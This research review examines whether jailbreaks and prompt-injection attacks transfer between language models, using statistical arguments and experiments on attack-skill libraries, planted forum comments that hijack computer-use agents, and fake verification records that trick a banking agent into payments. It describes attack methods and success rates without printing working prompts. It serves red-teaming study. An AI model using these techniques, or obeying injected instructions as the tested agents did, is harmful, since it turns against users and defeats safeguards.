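### How much overlap to expect

Suppose a tester sends the same 100 prompts to models A and B, and each model breaks on 60. If the failures were unrelated, B would break on 60% of the prompts that broke A, which is 36. The tester instead finds 50 prompts that broke both. The numbers in brackets are those expected by chance:

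| | B breaks | B refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A breaks** | 50 (36) | 10 (24) | 60 |
| **A refuses** | 10 (24) | 30 (16) | 40 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Since each model breaks on 60 prompts, the overlap has to lie between 20 and 60. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the rate at which two models fail together:

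joint failure rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between the failures. The example gives 0.50 = 0.36 + 0.24*ρ*, so *ρ* is about 0.58. Coincidence can't plausibly explain an overlap of 50 prompts. If the failures were unrelated, the overlap would typically fall within two or three prompts of 36, and 50 is nearly six standard deviations above 36.

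The calculation assumes, however, that every prompt is equally likely to succeed. Real attack sets contain prompts that break almost anything and prompts that break almost nothing. Suppose the 100 prompts are a mixture, and that for any given prompt the outcome on A has no influence on the outcome on B:

| Prompts | Chance of success on each model | Expected to break A | Expected to break B | Expected to break both |
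|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 very strong | 100% | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 40 middling | 50% | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 20 very weak | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **60** | **60** | **50** |

The mixture produces exactly the observed 50 without any flaw specific to A and B. When each prompt has the same probability of success on both models, the excess of joint successes over chance, as a share of prompts, equals the variance of that probability across prompts, here 0.14. Easy requests have the same effect as strong attacks, so the 40 very strong prompts might contain requests that both models would answer anyway.

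The excess can also come from shared resistance. Both models refused 30 prompts where chance predicts 16, so joint refusals exceed chance by 14, just as joint failures do. The two excesses are always equal when each model's totals are fixed. If both developers trained their models to refuse the same published jailbreaks, that could produce this table even if the remaining failures had nothing in common.

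Judge error can raise or lower the measured overlap. Errors that occur at random on each model make the failures look less related than they are. But if a prompt's wording leads the judge to mark harmless responses from both models as harmful, that prompt counts as a joint failure. Such errors would have to affect about 47 of the 100 prompts to explain the whole excess in the example. That is a lot, but judges can be very inaccurate. An audit by Chang and colleagues lowered the average non-refusal rate recorded by their judge from 0.528 to 0.278. Angell and colleagues also found that weak judges overstate transfer, often by counting a response as harmful merely because it isn't a refusal.

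A tester can answer the objection about strong prompts by sending the same set to many other models. If the 40 prompts that always break A and B also break nearly all the others, the overlap isn't evidence of a weakness specific to this pair. If they rarely work elsewhere, general strength can't explain the overlap. This check works only if the other models are different enough. If they all learned from the same data as A and B, a flaw from that data will affect every model, and the prompts that exploit it will seem generally strong.

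### Correlated errors on ordinary questions

Research on how often models make the same mistakes on ordinary questions has the same problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set of questions, with 349 models and usually ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Agreement was higher for models from the same company or with the same base architecture, but also for more accurate models. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection.

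Goel and colleagues found a similar trend among 130 models. They compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and more capable models made more similar mistakes. Two studies report strongly correlated errors in open-ended tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models estimate quantities that are hard to look up, and the errors of different models correlated at about 0.6 in most settings. Mistakes in the answer key would also produce such a correlation, but an audit flagged only 5.5% of the items, and removing them made little difference.

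These studies make it hard to treat models from different developers as unrelated. They don't establish that the models share flaws, because some questions are simply harder than others, just as some prompts are stronger. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two sets of questions that Kim and colleagues had used. They estimated the difficulty of each question with a model from educational testing:

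P(model *j* answers item *i* correctly) = Φ(*a*ᵢ*θ*ⱼ + *d*ᵢ)

Here *θ*ⱼ is the model's ability, *d*ᵢ is how easy the item is, and *a*ᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Φ turns the result into a probability. For a set of jailbreaks, *θ*ⱼ would be a model's general vulnerability and *d*ᵢ the strength of a prompt. Any correlation that remains after subtracting these probabilities is excess agreement. When Jo and colleagues let difficulty vary between items, most of the excess disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

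This seems to conflict with Goel and colleagues' conclusion that difficulty was not a significant confounder, but the two groups tested different things. Goel and colleagues tested whether similarity differed between easy and hard questions, and found only a slight rise on the hardest. Jo and colleagues measured how much agreement remained after accounting for each item's difficulty. They also treated every answer option as a separate item, so their estimate of difficulty includes how tempting each wrong answer is. If nearly all models choose the same wrong answer, the cause may be a badly written question or a misconception the models share, and Jo and colleagues count both as difficulty.

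Jo and colleagues prove that statistics alone can't remove this ambiguity. For any pattern of joint failures, some set of item-specific probabilities makes the models independent. In the example with 100 prompts, one could give both models a probability of 1 on the 50 prompts that broke both and 0 on the 30 that broke neither. On each of the other 20, the model that broke would get 1 and the other would get 0. These probabilities reproduce the table exactly without explaining any of the failures. A tester therefore has to decide, before looking at the results, which kinds of variation count as ordinary attack strength.

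Whether errors look correlated also depends on which models are compared. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI models, the models' errors seemed unrelated, because any question they all got wrong looked hard. Adding other developers' models revealed the correlation among the OpenAI models. In the larger collection of mostly open models, Jo and colleagues also found two clusters that matched the models' families and contributors better than their accuracy or subject strengths. They conclude that the models in this collection agree more than difficulty and ability can explain.

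Even a high correlation between models' errors may have little effect on how often they fail together. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether statements were true. In one analysis, which took the verdicts from the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, because that share also depends on how often each model is wrong.

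These studies all used questions that the models were meant to answer correctly. Refusal depends partly on other training, so two models may share gaps in knowledge but have different gaps in their safeguards. The results give reason to doubt that models fail independently and to control for difficulty, but they can't replace tests that use actual attacks.

### From the same failures to the same cause

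Even if the overlap exceeds what strong prompts, easy requests and judge error can explain, the models may still fail for different reasons. Gorbett and colleagues point out that models can produce identical outputs through different internal processes.

An adaptive attacker is much more likely to beat two models that have no weakness in common. Suppose there are ten techniques, and models A and B are each vulnerable to two of them, chosen at random. An attacker that tries all ten will always beat both models, but the chance that the models share at least one weakness is only 1 − (28/45), or about 38%. In the other 62% of cases, the techniques that work on A are different from the ones that work on B. A tester who records only that the same library or attacker beat both models can't tell these cases apart, so the record has to include which technique succeeded on each model.

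A specific overlap still makes a common cause more probable, even without looking inside the models. If an oddly worded prompt works on A and B but on no other model, two unrelated flaws would be a considerable coincidence. Angell and colleagues go further and attribute transfer in general to a flaw in how models represent their inputs internally. Testing such a claim requires changing the suspected cause and observing the effect. If training A to resist one entry also stops five others from working on it, those six entries probably exploit the same weakness in A. If the same training on B stops the same five, that is much stronger evidence of a common cause than any count of joint failures.

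## Tests of the same attacks on different model families

The most direct evidence of overlap in the prompts or strategies that work on different models comes from experiments that keep library entries fixed and change only the target model. These experiments can't show by themselves that the overlap has a common cause, but if attacks that work on one model rarely work on another, there is little overlap to explain.

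### Sixteen skills on eight models

Wen and colleagues built the starting library of their system, JailbreakSkill, from research papers, code repositories and other web sources. Some of its 16 skills disguise the wording of a request, others present it as code or a form to complete, and the rest place it in a fictional or professional setting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 plans the attacks, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B writes the prompts for skills that need a language model.

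The first test used each skill once per request on eight models: GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM 5.2 and a smaller model called MAGIC-14B. The requests came from two sets, HarmBench and AdvBench, the latter a set of 520 requests, so there were 16 combinations of model and request set.

The most successful skill worked well on most of the models, averaging 42.1% across these combinations, but it never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the AdvBench requests. Up to ten attempts per request with different skills succeeded on 41.9% of the same requests, so Claude's general robustness can't explain the failure. Perhaps Anthropic had trained the model against this approach.

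Choosing the best skill separately for each combination, after seeing the results, would have succeeded on 54.0% of requests. That is about 12 points more than the best single skill achieved on average, so the models differ in which skill works best on them, although choosing with hindsight slightly inflates the figure. For 72.6% of requests, at least one of the 16 skills worked. This figure is higher partly because it allows 16 attempts instead of one, and it does not measure how much the skills duplicate each other.

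JailbreakSkill takes advantage of these differences by learning which skills to try first. It ranks each skill within a category of harm by this score:

score = average judge score + 0.45 √(ln *N* / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of times the system has tried the skill in that category, and *N* is the number of attempts with all skills. The second term favours skills that the system has rarely tried. After 100 attempts in a category, it adds about 0.48 for a skill tried four times and 0.15 for one tried 40 times. With a budget of ten attempts, trying skills in this order succeeded on 72.0% of AdvBench requests, compared with 63.9% for a random order, and reduced the average number of queries from 5.98 to 4.14. Wen and colleagues didn't use a ranking learned on one model to attack another, which would have shown whether the same skills are strong on both.

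When the starting skills fail, the system groups the failed requests by category and looks for a common reason. It then revises a skill, combines several or creates a new one. On HarmBench, the new skills raised the average success rate on five models from 54.5% to 67.9%. These gains don't show that skills transfer between models, because the system developed new skills against each model's own refusals.

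### Identical prompts on new models

In their transfer test, Wen and colleagues sent identical prompts from seven of the new skills to each skill's original target and to two new models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM 5.2. The requests were new to the skills. The table gives each skill's results and the average harmfulness of GLM's responses on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Skill | Original target | Success on original target | Success on DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Success on GLM 5.2 | Harmfulness on GLM 5.2 |
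|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | GPT-5.4 | 46.5% | 77.2% | 58.4% | 0.88 |
| B | GPT-5.4 | 33.9% | 60.7% | 55.4% | 0.36 |
| C | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4% | 55.6% | 32.3% | 0.61 |
| D | GPT-5.4 | 23.6% | 33.6% | 6.4% | 0.07 |
| E | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.3% | 30.4% | 23.9% | 0.63 |
| F | GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 22.2% | 0.0% | 0.02 |
| G | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.4% | 4.5% | 3.0% | 0.74 |
| **Average** | | **36.2%** | **40.6%** | **25.6%** | **0.47** |

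On average, the skills kept their full effect on DeepSeek and lost about a third of it on GLM, but few individual skills followed this pattern. Skills A and B worked better on GLM than on their original target, with their average success rate rising from 40.2% to 56.9%. The average for the other five fell from 34.6% to 13.1%. The original target also doesn't predict how well a skill will transfer. Skills A, B, D and F all came from GPT-5.4, but their success rates on GLM ranged from 0% to 58.4%. GPT-5.4 and GLM may therefore share some weaknesses and not others.

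Skill F provides the clearest evidence of a difference between models. GLM is usually much easier to attack than GPT-5.4. The starting library succeeded on 66.4% of AdvBench requests to GLM and 13.9% of those to GPT-5.4. If attacks differed only in strength and models only in general vulnerability, every skill should work better on GLM, but Skill F worked better on GPT-5.4. Its success rates in the table are all multiples of one ninth, so they may be based on very few requests. However, it also worked better on GPT-5.4 in a separate set of 55 requests, succeeding on 30.9% of them, compared with none on GLM. Skill F apparently exploits something in GPT-5.4 that GLM lacks.

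The results for Skills A and B are harder to interpret because both skills could have succeeded on the two new models simply because those models are vulnerable to attacks in general. Easy requests probably explain little of this success. *AutoRISE* reports that plain AdvBench requests succeeded at most 6.5% of the time on any of 11 models, though those models did not include the versions of DeepSeek and GLM that Wen and colleagues tested.

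For skill A, the results show that some prompts broke both models. If 46.5% of the prompts broke GPT-5.4 and 77.2% broke DeepSeek, at least 23.7% must have broken both. If the failures were unrelated, about 36% would be expected to break both. Only a count of the prompts that broke both models could show whether the overlap was larger than that.

Wen and colleagues chose the seven skills that had made many previously failed requests succeed on their original targets. They didn't consider transfer when choosing, and they retested the skills on the original targets with new requests, which avoids an inflated starting rate. But these were among the strongest evolved skills, so a typical new skill may transfer less well. Both new models were also easier to attack with the starting library than any of the three original targets, so the test doesn't show whether the skills would work on a more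 resistant model.

### Partly harmful answers

Skills F and G both seem to fail on GLM, but in different ways. With skill F, the harmfulness score is close to zero, so GLM's responses contained almost no harmful information. With skill G, the responses usually contained specific harmful information but didn't fully meet the request, so most received a 3 or 4 instead of a 5. Even the responses that didn't count as successes had an average harmfulness of 0.74. Skill E shows a milder form of the same problem as skill G. The judge gave a 5 to about 11 of 46 responses and a 3 or 4 to another 26, so a threshold of 3 would raise the success rate from 24% to about 80%.

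The threshold affects how much weakness the models appear to share. Skill G barely transfers under the strict threshold, but by average harmfulness it did at least as well on DeepSeek (0.89) and GLM (0.74) as on Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.66). One possible explanation is that the models all discuss the subject in this setting but differ in how much detail they withhold.

*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) took 40 attacks it had developed on another model family, replayed them on GPT-5, and found a similar gap. Twenty-eight scored at least 4 out of 5, but only seven scored 5, so the transfer rate is 70% or 17.5%, depending on the threshold.

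### Old strategies, new prompts

Some systems keep their strategies fixed but let an attacker model write new prompts for each target. *SIR* (Xiong, Chen et al., 2026) tested this on computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The attacker plants a forum comment that the agent will read while doing a task for its user. An attack succeeds only if the agent carries out the attacker's instruction and completes the user's task. A program checks both by inspecting the computer afterwards, which avoids the errors a judge model could make.

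The system starts with 11 general principles written by people. When an attack fails, a language model examines what the agent did, proposes a reason for the failure and writes a new principle to get around it. Xiong and colleagues took two principles that the system had learned from failed attacks on Claude Opus 4.6. They added each one separately to the starting principles and attacked two other models, with up to ten attempts at each of 50 tasks and no further learning. The last column shows the system's results when it could learn from failed attacks on the target model itself.

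| Target | Starting principles | With first new principle | With second new principle | Learning on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10% | 16% | 14% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8% | 18% | 12% | 28% |

Even on a model from another developer, the better of the two principles produced about half the gain that learning directly on the target did. The baseline strengthens the experiment because it separates the effect of the new principle from that of the starting library and the ten attempts.

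But each percentage point represents only half a task. The first principle added three successes on Opus 4.8 and five on Gemini, and the second added two on each. For their main results, Xiong and colleagues used a test that takes the tasks on which two methods differ and calculates how often coin flips would favour one method at least as strongly. Applying the same test to the gain of five on Gemini gives a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, if the principle caused no new failures, and more if it caused any. For the smaller gains, the probability is at least 25%. Xiong and colleagues call the results "exploratory evidence", which seems right.

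If the gains are real, they indicate that the same strategies work across targets, but not that the same prompts do, because the attacker model, Grok 4.3, wrote new comments for each target. Testing an unrelated principle of similar length would have helped rule out the possibility that any extra advice makes the attacker try more varied approaches.

*Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger library on more targets. Its system, PIMiner, learned prompt-injection strategies by attacking two GPT-5 models and two Claude 4.5 models. Each library entry records which targets it seems to suit, which the indexes of ASTRA and AutoDAN-Turbo do not. PIMiner then attacked new models on 21 cases, with up to ten attempts per case. It succeeded in 76.2% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 61.9% against GPT-5.1 and 4.8% (one case) against Claude Opus 4.5. On a second set of 30 cases,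 the rates for these models were 86.7%, 53.3% and 3.3%, respectively.

As with AutoDAN-Turbo, similarity to the original targets doesn't explain which models were easier to attack. Claude Opus 4.5 was by far the hardest, even though two of the models PIMiner had learned on belong to the same family. Gemini was one of the easiest, though none of those models came from its family.

Comparisons with and without the library show that it helped on new targets. When Wang and colleagues gave it to PAIR, the method that rewrites a prompt after each failure, the success rate against GPT-4o mini rose from 14% to 52% with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the attacker. PIMiner's memory raised the average success rate on four new targets by 18 to 20 points. But that memory includes notes that PIMiner takes while attacking the new target, so not all of the gain is due to transfer. Wang and colleagues left Claude Opus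 4.5 out of this comparison because they considered the success rates against it too low to be informative.

### From resistant models to vulnerable ones

Larger experiments with fixed prompts show that how well attacks transfer between two models depends heavily on which model they were developed against. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) organised a public competition in which 464 people tried to attack 13 models. They then sent 2,679 successful attacks, unchanged, to all 13 models and two others.

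The 44 attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that broke Alibaba's Qwen3 VL never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but succeeded 25–64% of the time on more vulnerable models. Attacks don't always work twice, even on the same model. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had originally broken, at least half succeeded. Some attacks on Opus 4.5 may therefore work about as well on other models as they do on Opus.

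Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks which overcome strong safety training exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. A simpler explanation, which doesn't require the models to share a flaw, would account for much the same pattern. If each attack has a certain strength and each model a threshold above which attacks succeed, any attack strong enough for the most resistant model would work on all the others, while most attacks that succeed on the weakest model would work on no other.

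The competition also produced groups of nearly identical attacks, which are closer to evidence of a specific shared weakness. The largest group contains 63 attacks, all by one participant, that succeeded on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Almost the same text therefore worked on models from several developers. The group includes only successful attacks, so it doesn't show how often the same text failed. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model before trying it on another, which makes transfer look more common than it is.

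*AutoRISE* provides another comparison between easy and hard sources. It produced one set of 200 fixed prompts by attacking GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 3, and a second by attacking GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, which are harder to break. It then sent both sets to models that had contributed to neither:

| New target | Prompts from easier models | Prompts from harder models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 88.0% | 43.5% |
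| Phi-4-mini | 65.0% | 41.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.0% | 40.5% |
| Grok 4 | 21.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| **Average** | **40.0%** | **35.7%** |

The prompts from harder models transferred more evenly, which *AutoRISE* attributes to universal weaknesses in how models follow instructions. But two techniques account for 97% of the successful attacks behind that set of prompts. Success rates would also be similar across models if one technique worked on nearly all of them and the other on almost none. The strategy overlap would then involve only one strategy.

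The prompts from easier-to-attack models did best on GPT-4.1 mini, which is closely related to GPT-4.1. Other related models resisted them. The success rate was 86% on Grok 3, one of the original targets, but 21% on its successor, Grok 4. Sharing a developer evidently matters less than each model's general resistance to attacks, though Chang and colleagues found that reliable jailbreaks transfer more often between models built on the same base model.

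Two smaller experiments fit this pattern. *ContextualJailbreak* found that attacks developed on stronger open models often worked on smaller ones, while the largest open model resisted many attacks developed on other models. *JailBound* (2026) developed attacks on a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters and tested them unchanged on models from other families. The average success rate was 43.9% on a Gemma model and 41.2% on Llama 3.1 8B, but 29.5% on GPT-4.1 and 20.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

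### Attacks that reach few models

A tester can avoid favouring any one model by writing the attacks before choosing a target. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,000 attack templates at random from known techniques and had an experienced red-teamer design another 500. They called a template universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Of the 500 expert templates, 385 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the 1,500 templates was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

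Of the 500 expert templates, 385 were universal on one of Grok and Gemini and 231 on the other, so at least 116 were universal on both. If the results on the two models were unrelated, the expected overlap would be about 178, so this minimum doesn't point to a common cause. A template could also count as universal on the two models because of different fields.

The zeros for Claude and GPT are strong evidence that the leading systems do not all share a weakness that these templates can reliably exploit. They are weaker evidence about the models themselves, because Timm and colleagues tested commercial services, whose developers often add filters that screen requests and responses. A filter can block an attack that would have worked on the model alone. When checked against human labels, the automated judges also missed 23.6% of true successes, so a template that worked on 90% of requests could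 fall below the 75% threshold.

The most negative result comes from Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, whose company develops a check that blocks unauthorised payments by AI agents. He collected attacks from a public contest in which people tried to make a banking agent send money to a forbidden recipient. He then replayed 2,809 of them on 14 models from eight developers, without the payment check. When he replayed whole conversations, 73 attacks beat at least one model:

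| Models beaten | Number of attacks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33 |
| 2 | 28 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 |
| 6 or more | 0 |

When Uchibeke sent only the attacker's final message, ten attacks succeeded, each on a single model. He concludes that switching models would probably stop a known attack but provide no general protection.

Successful prompts rarely overlapped between models, but successful strategies overlapped more. Most of the successes came from 103 attacks that used the same trick, a false record that made it look as if the agent had already verified the recipient. These attacks succeeded 111 times on seven models from five developers, and never on the other seven. They therefore worked about 15% of the time on the vulnerable models. At that rate, even if all seven models had exactly the same flaw, an attack that beat one of them would usually fail on the next. Since Uchibeke ran each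 conversation only once per model, his counts don't show whether an attack exploits a shared weakness unreliably or exploits a quirk of one model.

The contest also shows how a test can produce overlap without any shared weakness. In one level of the contest, the agent's instructions allowed payments to an approved recipient, and 809 of 1,293 prompts led all 14 models to make such a payment. In another, the agent had instructions to use the payment tool and an assurance that a guard would intercept the transfer. With the guard removed, 13 attacks produced payments from 13 of the 14 models, largely because the models were following their instructions.

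## Similar internal representations as an explanation

When one attack breaks models from several developers, the cause may be how developers train models to refuse. Safety training may not cover everything the models can do, or it may conflict with training to be helpful. A third possibility is that the models represent text internally in similar ways, so a prompt that misleads one also misleads others. If either of the first two explanations is right, any models trained in the usual way should share weaknesses. If the third is right, the overlap should be largest between models with the most similar internal representations.

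### Gaps and conflicts in safety training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the first two explanations. The first, mismatched generalization, is that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. For example, a model can learn to read an unusual encoding in pretraining without ever seeing a refusal in that encoding, so it understands a harmful request but doesn't refuse it. The second, competing objectives, is that developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to refuse. An attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would go against the first two aims.

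Wei and colleagues tested these ideas by using them to design attacks on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests, including all 32 from the developers' own red teaming. When Wei and colleagues changed only the wording that was supposed to create a conflict, the attacks stopped working.

Those models are long outdated, but the explanations are still in use. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that techniques a model resists separately can succeed in combination, and presents this as support for mismatched generalization. If every developer combines broad pretraining with a narrower set of refusals, their models will probably have many of the same gaps, even if they work differently inside.

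Both explanations fit almost any successful attack after the fact, but they don't predict which pairs of models will fail together or explain why a skill that works on GPT-5.4 should fail on GLM 5.2. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the specific reasons safeguards fail as still insufficiently understood.

### Measuring how alike two models are

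Each layer of a language model turns the text it processes into long lists of numbers, called representations. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the representations of different AI models are converging towards a shared statistical model of reality. Angell and colleagues apply this idea to jailbreaks. If a jailbreak exploits a flaw in how a model represents a prompt, models with similar representations should have similar flaws.

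The numbers themselves can't be compared directly, because models use lists of different lengths and the same position can mean different things. Angell and colleagues therefore compare which prompts each model places close together. They gave every model the same 10,000 harmless instructions and took the representation of each one from a point 80% of the way through the layers. For each prompt they then listed the 100 prompts with the nearest representations. Each entry in such a list is a link from one prompt to another, and the similarity of two models is:

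similarity = links found in both models / links found in either model

A case with two prompts, P and Q, and two neighbours for each shows how this works:

| Prompt | Neighbours in model A | Neighbours in model B | Links in both | Links in either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Q, R | Q, S | 1 | 3 |
| Q | P, S | P, R | 1 | 3 |
| **Total** | **4 links** | **4 links** | **2** | **6** |

The similarity is 2/6, or about 0.33. With 10,000 prompts and 100 neighbours each, two unrelated models would share about one neighbour per prompt by chance, for a similarity of 0.005. Angell and colleagues rarely found values above 0.5, where two models share about 67 of every 100 neighbours.

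Whether models converge depends partly on the measure. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) used centred kernel alignment and found that untrained models scored 0.864 while trained models scored 0.612, so much of the similarity on that measure must come from the architecture rather than from learning. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposed a narrower, "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the overlap between neighbours still grows with model size after calibration, but the growth in centred kernel alignment largely disappears. This favours the measure that Angell and colleagues chose. However, they chose the 80% point because it predicted transfer best, which probably makes their correlation look somewhat stronger than it would at a layer fixed in advance.

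*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that similarity also depends on the texts used to measure it. When Angell (2026) presented the study in a talk, a listener objected to the use of harmless prompts, arguing that a Llama model would represent harmless text almost identically before and after refusal training, but would refuse harmful requests only afterwards. Angell accepted that such counterexamples exist, but argued that a correlation is more impressive when the measure contains no information about refusal. Both points seem right. All the models in the study had safety training, so the results don't apply to a pair in which only one model has had it.

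### Similar models rank attacks alike

Angell and colleagues tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and collected ten responses to each prompt from every model, more than two million in all. A prompt's strength on a model is again its average score across the ten responses, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its success is the highest of those scores.

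Collecting several responses to each prompt matters because, for nearly one prompt in five, the ten responses included both a score of 0 and a score of 1. A single response could have made the same attack look perfect or useless. In his talk, Angell said that even ten responses are nowhere near enough to find rare failures.

Twenty models form 380 ordered pairs of a source and a target. For each pair, Angell and colleagues asked how well a prompt's strength on the source predicts whether it breaks the target, which they defined as a success of at least 0.5. Their measure, the transfer AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that broke the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that didn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect prediction. It describes the ranking of the prompts, not how many succeed:

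| Prompt | Strength on source | Target X | Target Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | breaks | breaks |
| 2 | 0.6 | refuses | breaks |
| 3 | 0.3 | refuses | breaks |
| 4 | 0.1 | refuses | refuses |
| **Share of prompts that succeed** | | **25%** | **75%** |
| **Transfer AUROC** | | **1** | **1** |

Target Y is three times as easy to break as target X, but the AUROC is the same because, on each target, the prompts that succeed are the ones that were strongest on the source. A high AUROC therefore doesn't mean that most attacks transfer. It also doesn't rule out general attack strength as the explanation, because if some prompts are better than others against every model, the AUROC will be high for every source-target pair.

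Angell and colleagues averaged transfer in the two directions for each pair of models and compared the result with the pair's similarity. No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer, but some pairs of dissimilar models showed strong transfer. High similarity seems to be enough for the same attacks to be strong against both models, but it isn't necessary. General attack strength could explain the strong transfer between dissimilar models.

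In his talk, Angell said that similarity "loosely correlates" with transfer and might be a proxy for something else, and shared lineage is an obvious candidate. Averaging the two directions leaves 190 distinct pairs of models, 57 of them within the same family. Models in the same family tend to be more similar, but they may also share training data and safety training. The correlation is stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that the effect grows with scale. However, only six models are that large, and three of those are Llama models of the same size.

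Two other studies show why it is hard to separate similarity from lineage. *One Leak Away* (2025) trained a simple classifier to predict, from a Llama 2 model's representation of a jailbreak, whether the jailbreak would also work on versions of that model fine-tuned for other purposes. The classifier was right at least about 75% of the time, even for a version not used to train it. This shows that representations contain information about transfer, but only between a model and its descendants. In *JailBound*, attacks developed on a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters succeeded 35.5% of the time on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 50.2% of the time on a small Llama model, which is less closely related. Among the Llama models, the rate ranged from 24.0% to 50.2%. The paper concludes that such results do not establish that family similarity or shared refusal weaknesses play a causal role.

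*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026), a later version of the same study, reports that attacks which give the model a persona transfer far more often than attacks which encode the request. It suggests that attacks in ordinary language exploit representations that models share, while encodings exploit the quirks of particular models. But encoded attacks may also transfer less because some models can't decode the request, in which case the attack fails whether or not the safeguards work. Persona attacks also set helpfulness against harmlessness, as Angell noted in his talk, so competing objectives could also explain why they transfer well.

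### Making two models more alike

A correlation can't show that similarity causes transfer, so Angell and colleagues tried to change the similarity through distillation, training one model (the student) on another's (the teacher's) answers to harmless instructions. They added 5,120 of the student's own refusals to the training data to keep it from losing its safeguards. They used three teacher-student pairs, each combining two model families: Llama 3.1 8B as teacher for Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 7B for Llama 3.2 3B, and Gemma 2 27B for Qwen2.5 14B.

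In the last pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the two models went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbours to sharing about 59. In the other two pairs, similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Angell called the gain in transfer from student to teacher "a little bit marginal" for the fixed set of 10,329 prompts, though it was larger for the larger models. For attacks optimised against the student, the gain was again marginal in the smallest pair, but the success rate on the teacher rose by almost half in relative terms in the next pair and by more in the largest.

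The experiment doesn't isolate similar representations as the cause of this gain, because the training also changed how the student writes, what it refuses and probably much else. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (Konig, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence that distillation on harmless data can also pass on a teacher's undesirable traits. The student may have picked up the teacher's habits of refusal and compliance directly, with the similarity in representations as a side effect.

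Angell and colleagues' measure of transfer allows another explanation. The teacher never changed, so the same attacks broke it before and after the training, which changed only which attacks were strong on the student. Suppose 100 attacks are strong on the student before the training and 40 of them work on the teacher. If the student then learns to resist 20 attacks that the teacher also resists, 80 strong attacks remain, and the 40 that work on the teacher are half of them. Transfer has risen from 40% to 50% although no additional attack breaks both models.

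Something like this happened with at least one strategy. A well-known persona attack had an average strength of almost 0.9 on Qwen2.5 7B but worked poorly on Llama 3.1 8B. After training on Llama's harmless answers, Qwen resisted it much better. The student had become more like its teacher, as the hypothesis predicts, but by gaining its resistance rather than its weaknesses. The attacks optimised against the student are less open to this objection because they were new. However, Angell and colleagues tuned them to draw out answers written by the student, which had learned to write like the teacher. These attacks may have transferred better partly because the teacher was more likely to produce such text.

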